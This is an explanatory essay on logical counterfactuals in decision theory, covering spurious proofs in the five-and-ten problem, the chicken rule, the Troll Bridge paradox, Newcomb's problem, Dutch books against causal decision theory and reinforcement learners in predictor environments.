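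If we replace "provable" with "true", much the same steps "prove" any sentence, even a false one. This is Curry's paradox. Most logicians respond by restricting the statements a theory can contain about the truth of its own sentences. They accept Löb's theorem, because whether a proof exists is an ordinary question of arithmetic.

Now let P be "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". Suppose P is provable. The program will find the proof and take the $5, because 5 is more than 0. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is vacuously true. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this implication by examining its own code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and it takes the $5.

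Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Each step is valid, and the conclusion is true in the logician's sense of "if". A longer search doesn't help, since it makes the program more likely to find the proof. Experience doesn't help either, because the program never takes the $10. Limited computing power doesn't reliably prevent the problem, since Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

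The example is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the program takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 only by default. A fairer program would look for any proof about what taking each bill leads to, and take the better bill. Its choice would depend on the order in which it searched for proofs. There is a short proof that the $10 bill is worth $10 in a world this simple, but in a complicated world the program might find a spurious proof before the useful one.

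### Getting the program to take the $10

Causal surgery gives the right answer immediately. We set the program's action to "take the $10", just as we set Joe's homework, and disconnect it from the code that would have produced a different action. The program then gets $10.

Soares and Fallenstein object that surgery requires somebody to decide where to cut the model. A detailed model of a computer contains many transistors and no single variable called "the action". A simpler model could have one but might omit important facts, for example that some decisions take so much computation that the machine overheats. Surgery also changes one machine's action without changing that of any other machine running the same program, even though the two must do the same thing.

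Another remedy, called the chicken rule, is to make the program act against any proof about its own choice. If it proves that it won't take the $10, it immediately takes the $10. The program can do this because proving that it will take the $5 is not the same as taking it, as a reply to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* points out. If the program's logic is consistent, it will never find such a proof, because the rule would make its conclusion false.

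The rule also blocks the spurious argument at its first step. The program can no longer infer from "P is provable" that it takes the $5, because the rule might have made it take the $10. That would happen if its logic were inconsistent, since an inconsistent logic proves everything. The program can't rule out an inconsistency, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains.

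Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that gets similar protection without a separate rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome under consideration. If it could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove, vacuously, that the action leads to the best outcome, so it would take that action. But the same method gives absurd recommendations for simpler programs. If a program always picks the lowest of three prizes, the method may recommend the middle one, because the program never picks it and so it is vacuously true that picking it leads to the best outcome. The method also needs a proof of what an action leads to, which is often impossible to find when chance plays a part.

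Exploration avoids the division by zero by giving both actions some probability. But it carries the danger of traps, and the reason for an unusual action can distort the calculation. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays have hit its circuits. When the agent supposes that it takes that action, it expects to be damaged and would pay a lot to be reset. If resetting cost $20, the $10 bill would seem to be worth −$10. Random exploration is a better reason for an unusual action than cosmic rays, but only if nothing else in the world depends on whether the agent is exploring.

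### Exploring less and less

Jessica Taylor found a way for an agent to get the benefit of exploration without exploring. Her agent consults a conditional oracle, an imaginary black box that compares how likely the agent is to succeed given each of two actions, and takes the action the oracle ranks higher. The oracle's answers must be correct for a world that includes both the agent and the oracle.

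An agent that was certain to take the $5 could get any answer about the $10, because the conditional probability would again be 0/0. Taylor therefore considers a series of slightly unreliable oracles that have some chance of giving each possible answer, so the agent has some chance, p, of taking the $10. The probability that it gets $10, given that it takes the $10, is then p/p. This is 1 however small p is, so taking the $10 comes out better than taking the $5.

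Taylor accepts only oracles that are the limit of such a series as the chance of a wrong answer shrinks to zero. She proved that an agent with one of these oracles always takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can correctly judge that taking the $5 would be worse, even though it never does so. An agent that knows the rules of its world can therefore get some counterfactuals right by reasoning alone.

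The method is less reliable when a decision has several stages. Suppose one part of an agent can stop and get 0, or pass control to a second part, which chooses between 0.5 and 1. The second part should choose 1. But suppose the rare mistakes in the series of unreliable oracles tend to occur together, so that the first part stops in 60 per cent of the rare cases where the second part would choose 1. The agent then expects only 0.4 if the second part chooses 1, so the second part chooses 0.5. It still does so in the limit, where the first part never stops. Taylor considered this a serious problem because a threat that nobody carries out can still make the agent choose badly.

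### A safe bridge that the agent won't cross

Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a stranger weakness in the chicken rule. An agent gets +10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying on its own side. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest value, so it crosses only if it has proved that crossing is worth +10, or at least 0. It can reason as follows:

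1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. I must also have proved that crossing leads to +10 or 0.
3. My logic has then contradicted itself, so the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing leads to −10.

The agent therefore does not cross. But its logic is ordinary arithmetic, which almost everyone believes is consistent, so the troll would have left the bridge alone.

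A reader of Demski's post replied that this reasoning sounds quite sane. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe, which would mean proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. This is a good defence of not crossing for an agent that acts only on proofs. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, not to its decision.

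The defence fails for an agent that weighs probabilities. Suppose the agent is certain of everything it can prove and follows a version of the chicken rule, crossing if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent thought there was one chance in a thousand that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, crossing should be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98, and it should cross.

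But if it could prove that crossing leads to −10, it would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It could then cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, it can again prove that crossing leads to −10. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its score by only a millionth of a point, because it is certain the explosion would happen.

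Random exploration doesn't solve the problem, because exploring is also a bad reason to cross and the troll can punish it. Demski also considers an agent based on a logical inductor, an algorithm that prices mathematical and empirical claims like a market. No efficient trader can exploit these prices without limit. He reports, without giving the proof, that such an agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, then find the argument and never cross again. An agent that learned only from rewards and did no logical reasoning could keep crossing, provided it initially expected crossing to be good.

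The agent refuses to cross the bridge because crossing would be evidence of a fault in its logic, much as Susan in the smoking lesion problem might refuse to smoke because doing so is evidence of a lesion that smoking can't cause. In a comment, Demski compares this to a chess player who avoids a move because only a madman would play it. The player assumes that if he made the move, he would be mad and would play the rest of the game terribly, so the move looks bad. But it may look mad only because he always avoids it. He should first work out what the move leads to, assuming he keeps playing sensibly.

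### Demski's way across

Giving up the chicken rule would let the agent cross, but it would also bring back the ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common. Another option is to change the logic. Priest describes systems of arithmetic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything and Löb's proof fails, but they give up modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the inconsistency Löb's theorem produces in the usual ones. But even if a new logic prevented the agent from proving that crossing is disastrous, the agent would still need a way to work out that crossing is worth 10.

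Demski also considers an agent that follows its own proofs less strictly. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he finds this unsatisfactory because improving such an agent's reasoning could make its decisions worse.

Demski traces the trouble to how the agent evaluates an action. It adds "I cross" to what it knows and sees what follows. Once it has proved that crossing leads to −10, adding "I cross" must give −10. An agent could instead have a counterfactual expectation for crossing that it doesn't calculate from the conditional expectation. He thinks the two expectations should be equal in reality, because otherwise someone could make money by betting against the agent, but that they don't have to be equal in every situation the agent imagines.

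Suppose the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations are both +10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and it acts on the counterfactual ones. If it proved that crossing leads to −10, its conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at +10. It would then cross because crossing looked good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. So a proof that crossing leads to −10 would not make it true, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. The agent never finds the proof, and in reality both expectations for crossing stay at +10.

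The troll could start punishing any agent whose two expectations differ in the imagined situation. Demski thinks that would be a different and less interesting problem, because the troll would be punishing every agent that doesn't reason in the way that prevents crossing. No agent could then get the +10, so staying would be sensible.

The proposal shows a way out of the paradox but does not yet give us an agent. We can write +10 into a program by hand, but then we have done the program's reasoning for it. A general solution needs a rule that brings the two expectations together as the agent learns, without forcing them to agree in every imagined situation. Demski suggests starting from bets that are refunded if their condition is false, and pricing them so that a proof of "crossing leads to −10" doesn't automatically settle the bet. That would mean rejecting the usual definition of conditional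 probability as a ratio. He says he has not constructed such an agent, and his solution remains unproven.

### Learning from other agents' choices

An agent might also learn logical counterfactuals from similar cases, where the cases are other computations instead of other people. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a series of agents, each of which can compute what all the earlier ones did. Traders in a market predict what the world will be like for each action an agent might take. After the agent acts, the market rewards the traders according to how accurate their predictions were for the action it took. The next agent uses the predictions of the more successful traders to evaluate its options.

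Benson-Tilsen writes that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a baseline. The scheme gives the agent more cases, but if every earlier agent took the $5, they are all cases of that action. A trader who predicted that the $10 bill would be worth nothing has then never lost money on that prediction, so the next agent may believe it and take the $5 as well.

Nisan Stiennon's *An environment for studying counterfactuals* proposes a way to test agents rather than build them. The agent gives a prediction for every action. The environment then usually takes the action those predictions favour, but occasionally explores by taking another. Stiennon judges the agent by how much value it gets and how accurate its prediction was for the action taken.

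However, the agent's observation can reveal whether the environment is about to explore. Suppose it also reveals which of the two bills is forged today. An agent that ignores the observation can make reasonable predictions, because exploration gives both actions some probability, but it will sometimes take the forged bill. An agent that uses the observation may learn that there will be no exploration today. One action then has zero probability, and predicting its outcome again requires dividing by zero. A good agent would have to use the information about the forgery and still evaluate both bills.

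A similar problem affects agents that explore only in the early stages of their reasoning, since by the later stages they know which action they will take. Stiennon hoped an agent that did well in the test environment would show how to define counterfactuals for logical inductors, but the post does not provide one. One reader objected to using exploration at all. He argued that an agent is unsure what it will do until it finishes thinking, and that a good theory should need no more uncertainty than that.

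### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Taylor argues in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that the logical counterfactuals researchers are looking for can't exist. She imagines a robot that learns its own source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A and finds that A outputs X, but it remembers feeling that it could have taken Y. A world in which A outputs Y contradicts itself, so the robot can reason about that world only for so long before it reaches the contradiction.

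One alternative is to deny that any fact exists about what would have happened. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can usefully ask what follows from taking X and from taking Y. Once it has taken X, claims about what follows from Y are vacuous. On this view, whether a decision was good depends on what the judge knows, so it is hard for one agent to assess another's choice. Spurious proofs also remain a danger if the robot becomes certain of its action too early.

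Taylor prefers a second alternative, in which a robot that took Y would have had different source code. It would have seen B instead of A when it read its code, so the imagined world contains no contradiction. This also avoids the problem with spurious proofs. A proof that program A takes the $5 can't show what would happen if the robot took the $10, because then it would not be running A. But this means that what the robot sees when it reads its code depends on what it does later, which makes the analysis harder. Taylor acknowledges that nobody has fully worked out the theory.

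Demski objected in the comments that a world in which the robot runs different code could differ from ours in other ways. Suppose the robot has learned from long experience that the left path pays $10 and the right path $5. It then considers what kind of world would contain a robot that goes right after such experience. It might conclude that the right path pays $1,000 today in one in ten such worlds and $5 in the rest. Going right would then seem to be worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 5 = $104.50, so the robot would go right and get $5. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine that a program that always maximises money would choose the smaller amount.

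An agent choosing between two bills doesn't need a full description of a contradictory world, though Taylor is right that no such description is possible. Mathematicians often reason usefully from a false assumption for many pages before reaching a contradiction. The agent only has to infer "I get $10" from "I take the $10" without using facts about its own source code. Most people do this easily, but nobody yet has a general rule for which facts to leave out.

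## Can experience show what an action is worth when others predict it?

An agent that has often taken the $5 bill and often taken the $10 bill can learn what each is worth from what it received, without having to prove it. Learning from experience is harder when somebody predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction, because the outcome then depends on what the predictor expected as well as on what the agent does.

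The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is nearly always right has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, or left it empty if she expected the agent to two-box.

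According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action whose effects it expects to be best. The agent cannot change what is already in the boxes, and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone, so it should take both. Evidential decision theory uses conditional expectations instead. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent that learned it had one-boxed would expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and one that learned it had two-boxed would expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Under this theory, the agent should therefore one-box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) holds that neither theory describes the causal structure of the problem accurately.

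One-boxers usually leave with more money. Causal theorists accept this but reply that two-boxers took the most money they could get, since the contents of the boxes were already settled when they chose.

### Would two-boxing have paid $11?

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers an agent that plays Newcomb's problem many times. The small box contains $1, and the large box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the large box. The agent gets its expectations from a logical inductor, in which traders bet on competing hypotheses.

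Under the physical hypothesis, the contents of the boxes don't depend on the choice. If the agent one-boxes with probability q, one-boxing is worth 10q dollars and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10q dollars. Under the logical hypothesis, the prediction always matches the choice, so one-boxing is worth $10 and two-boxing is worth $1.

| Chance of one-boxing | Physical hypothesis: one-box / two-box | Logical hypothesis: one-box / two-box |
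|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 / $1 | $10 / $1 |
| 50% | $5 / $6 | $10 / $1 |
| 100% | $10 / $11 | $10 / $1 |

When the agent is certain to two-box, both hypotheses imply that it will get $1, and it does. The hypotheses differ only about one-boxing, which the agent doesn't try. An agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis always expects $1 more from two-boxing, so it two-boxes and sees no reason to experiment.

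At 50 per cent, the agent's payoffs match the logical hypothesis, but a believer in the physical hypothesis can explain them too. The agent gets $10 if it one-boxes and $1 if it two-boxes, as the logical hypothesis implied, whereas the physical hypothesis implied $5 and $6. After one-boxing, an agent that believes the physical hypothesis can reason that the $5 was an average over a full box and an empty one, and that it now knows the box was full. It concludes that two-boxing would have paid $11.

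Nothing the agent observes can refute that figure. The agent could even open the small box and count $11 in total. A perfect predictor leaves the large box empty whenever the agent takes both boxes, so the agent will never take both and leave with $11, but the physical hypothesis doesn't imply that it will.

### Refunding the bets

Suppose a trader who believes the logical hypothesis enters the market when the chance of one-boxing is 50 per cent. She pays $5 for a claim to whatever one-boxing would pay, and charges $6 for a claim to whatever two-boxing would pay. If the agent one-boxes, the claim she bought is worth $10, so she gains $5. But the other traders now think two-boxing would have paid $11, so she loses $5 on the claim she sold. If the agent two-boxes, she gains $5 on the claim she sold and loses $5 on the one she bought. Either way she breaks even, although she was right about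 every payment that anyone could check. Demski suspects that such traders can't make a profit, but leaves open whether they break even or lose money.

Now suppose the market refunds every bet about an action that the agent doesn't take. The trader gains $5 whichever action the agent chooses, and the believers in the physical hypothesis lose $5. If this continues, the believers run out of money, and the agent comes to expect $10 from one-boxing and $1 from two-boxing.

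Refunds help only while the agent sometimes takes each action, because the market refunds every bet about an action the agent never takes. The bets would also have to be the kind Demski proposed for the troll's bridge.

Sam Eisenstat once defended the agent that keeps believing in the $11. If it one-boxes only as an experiment, it may suspect that the predictor fills the large box to reward experiments and would leave it empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. Every $10 it has received fits this suspicion. Demski agrees that nobody could learn the truth about such a predictor. But he wants an agent to be able to learn by trial that a $10 bill is worth more than a $5 bill, and a learning rule that protects the physical hypothesis so well makes this harder. I think he is right to worry, because an agent could defend almost any belief by supposing that its experiments are rigged.

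### The coin game again

In the unfair coin game, the agent never wins but comes to value each side at 50p, because she holds her opponent's coin fixed when she compares her options. If she thinks she will probably play heads, then her opponent, who sees her coin first, will probably play tails, so tails looks better to her. Once she expects to play tails, heads looks better. Her expectations settle where she thinks she is equally likely to play either side, because only then do the two look equally good.

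Demski writes that the evidential agent keeps playing for the imaginary 50p. This must be a slip, because his argument requires the causal agent. An evidential agent who understands the game expects to gain nothing from either side, so she would accept 25p to sit out.

### A ticket bought for $2 and sold for $1

Demski argues that anyone whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees they lose money. For example, if the agent in the repeated Newcomb game believes the physical hypothesis and gives itself a 50 per cent chance of one-boxing, its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is $5. Its conditional expectation is $10, because it knows that the predictor is perfect.

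1. Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a ticket. If the agent one-boxes, the ticket pays whatever it gets from the box, minus $5. If it two-boxes, the ticket pays nothing. The agent values the ticket at 0.5 × ($10 − $5) = $2.50 and buys it for $2.
2. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $1. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it two-boxed, the ticket would be worthless. If it one-boxed, it would expect $5 from the box, so the ticket would be worth $5 − $5 = $0. Either way, it prefers the $1.

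The agent has lost $1 whatever it does next, and the bookmaker didn't need to predict its choice. If the agent's two expectations for one-boxing had been equal, it would have valued a ticket written the same way at $0 both times.

A causal theorist can reply that the agent should know it will two-box. The ticket is then worthless from the start, so the agent won't buy it. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an action the agent is certain it won't take.

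She can also reply that the bet changes the problem, because an agent that holds a ticket on one-boxing has a new reason to one-box. The bookmaker can make the stakes so small that this hardly matters. But an agent that foresees selling the ticket for half of what it paid has a good reason not to buy it, however small the stakes.

### Paying 20 cents to avoid a sale

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which an agent loses despite knowing all the rules in advance. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, so he should expect to lose $0.25 on whichever box he buys (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25) and would do better to buy neither.

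A causal buyer treats the contents of the boxes as unaffected by his choice. He knows that the seller filled at least one box, because she can't have predicted that he would buy both. He must therefore think that at least one box has a 50 per cent chance or better of containing money, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying it. He buys it, but once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

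The seller turns the expected loss into a certain one by offering on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead, and on Monday he expects to lose 25 cents on it. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance. If she were right 55 per cent of the time, she could put in $2.10 instead of $3. At least one box would seem to the buyer to be worth $1.05 or more, while the box he bought would contain 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents, on average. People are predictable enough for this, judging by an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 per cent more often than it lost in about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer could avoid losing money on average by tossing a coin, unless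 the seller could see him toss it and emptied the boxes when he did.

A better reply is that people often have good reasons to disagree with their earlier selves. A causal agent in Newcomb's problem would pay to commit himself to one-boxing before the predictor examines him, but not afterwards, because only an early commitment can affect what she puts in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this, but point out that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer learns nothing new before the sale. I find this convincing, though it doesn't show that evidential decision theory is right. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski notes that both theories lead agents to disagree with their earlier selves in some problems, and asks why this one kind of disagreement should count so heavily.

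The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, defends causal decision theory against a similar case, devised by Arif Ahmed. Pressing a button costs you $1 if a reliable predictor expected you to press it and earns you $1 if she didn't. You can then bet that she was right, winning 50 cents if she was and losing $1.50 if she wasn't. If you press and take the bet, you lose 50 cents whatever she predicted. But if you are 70 per cent sure that she expected you to press, and know you will take the bet, not pressing is worth 0.3 × $0.50 − 0.7 × $1.50 = −$0.90, so pressing looks better.

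Schwarz answers that you shouldn't still hold to the 70 per cent after deliberating. Once you are convinced that not pressing is right, you should also believe that the predictor foresaw it. You then expect to win 50 cents by not pressing and taking the bet, and you have no reason to change your mind. In his version of causal theory, an agent should choose the best of the decisions that are stable in this way.

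That answer doesn't help the man buying boxes, because none of his options is stable. If he expects to buy one box, the other looks full, and if he expects to buy neither, both look full. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he could instead consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set least favourable to it. He would then refuse to buy a box but could still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

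### What reinforcement learners settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that have no theory to guide them. They estimate the value of each action from past rewards and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy, meaning the probability of each action, but not which action it will choose each time. If the agent one-boxes with probability q, the large box contains a reward of 10 with probability q. Two-boxing adds 5.

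On average, one-boxing therefore pays 10q and two-boxing pays 5 + 10q. The agent's average reward for the whole policy is

q × 10q + (1 − q) × (5 + 10q) = 5 + 5q,

so it would do best to one-box every time and get 10. But suppose it starts by one-boxing 90 per cent of the time. It gets an average of 9 when it one-boxes and 14 when it two-boxes, so it learns to two-box more often. The predictor then leaves the large box empty more often. By the time the agent one-boxes only 10 per cent of the time, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6, and two-boxing still looks better by 5. It ends up two-boxing every time and getting 5, half of what it could have had, even though it was right at every stage about which action paid more.

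Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes is the best one available when the environment responds to that policy. In their Newcomb problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. The theorem assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate for every action, which normally requires it to keep exploring. An agent that stopped exploring early might never discover that two-boxing adds 5, and could keep one-boxing for 10.

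Some agents never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent must avoid being in the same city as Death, who knows its policy. The only ratifiable policy is to choose between two cities with equal probability. An agent that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate can't follow this policy, so it keeps switching between the cities. Agents that mix their actions more gradually settled in many of the experiments if they reduced the randomness slowly enough.

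Self-driving cars could face a mild form of the same difficulty. Suppose a company lets its car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may look clearly better. Once many such cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front, and journeys take longer. The experiment would correctly measure the effect of driving carefully on one day, but that is a poor guide to the effect of a policy that everyone knows about.

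### Acts, policies and copies

The result would be different if the predictor predicted each action with fixed accuracy, as in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues note that this is an ordinary learning problem. For example, an agent that just averaged its winnings in Demski's game would find that one-boxing paid $10 and two-boxing $1, provided it tried both. It would not estimate whether two-boxing would have paid $11 in a round when it one-boxed. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), also found experimentally that standard learning agents in Newcomb's problem came to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

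An agent can do well against a predictor of policies if it records the results of each policy instead of each act. It would find that always one-boxing yields 10 a round and always two-boxing yields 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents that learned this way came to prefer the policy with the highest conditional expectation. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a wider class of environments, which can run copies of the agent to determine what it would do in other circumstances, and one-boxing is the best strategy there too. So an agent can learn from experience what works, but to decide what to record, it must first know whether the predictor responds to its acts or its policy.

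*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, in which agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. They can therefore treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If the other copy's choice is fixed, an agent always gets more by refusing. But an agent that thinks its copy has a 90 per cent chance of making the same choice expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from refusing.

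Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' initial hypotheses include the true one, their predictions converge to the truth, and each agent comes close to making the best response to its own beliefs. They also show how to construct ideal agents that meet this condition. However, the guarantee covers only predictions of what actually happens, so an agent can still be wrong about what would follow from an action it never takes, such as pulling the untested slot-machine arm.

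### A full box that the agent never takes wrongly

That problem is worst in a version of the game that Demski discusses in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, where both boxes are transparent. The small box contains $100. A perfect predictor first runs a simulation in which the agent sees $1,000 in the large box. The real agent then finds the large box full if the simulated agent took only that box, and empty otherwise.

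The real agent therefore never takes both boxes after seeing that the large one is full, so it can believe anything about what would happen if it did. If it starts out believing that the result would be very bad, it takes only the large box and gets $1,000 each time. If it starts out believing that the result would be very good, it normally finds the large box empty and gets $100. Exploring doesn't help it test either belief, because a perfect predictor foresees the experiments too.

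Demski noticed that the agent does have some relevant evidence. It can work out what it would do if it saw a full box by running its decision procedure on that imaginary observation. It could then compare what it receives in rounds when the answer is "take both" with what it receives in other rounds, and see that being disposed to take both costs it $900. Demski had not found a way to turn this into a working learning algorithm, and he later withdrew his support for the essay's general approach, though not for most of its observations.
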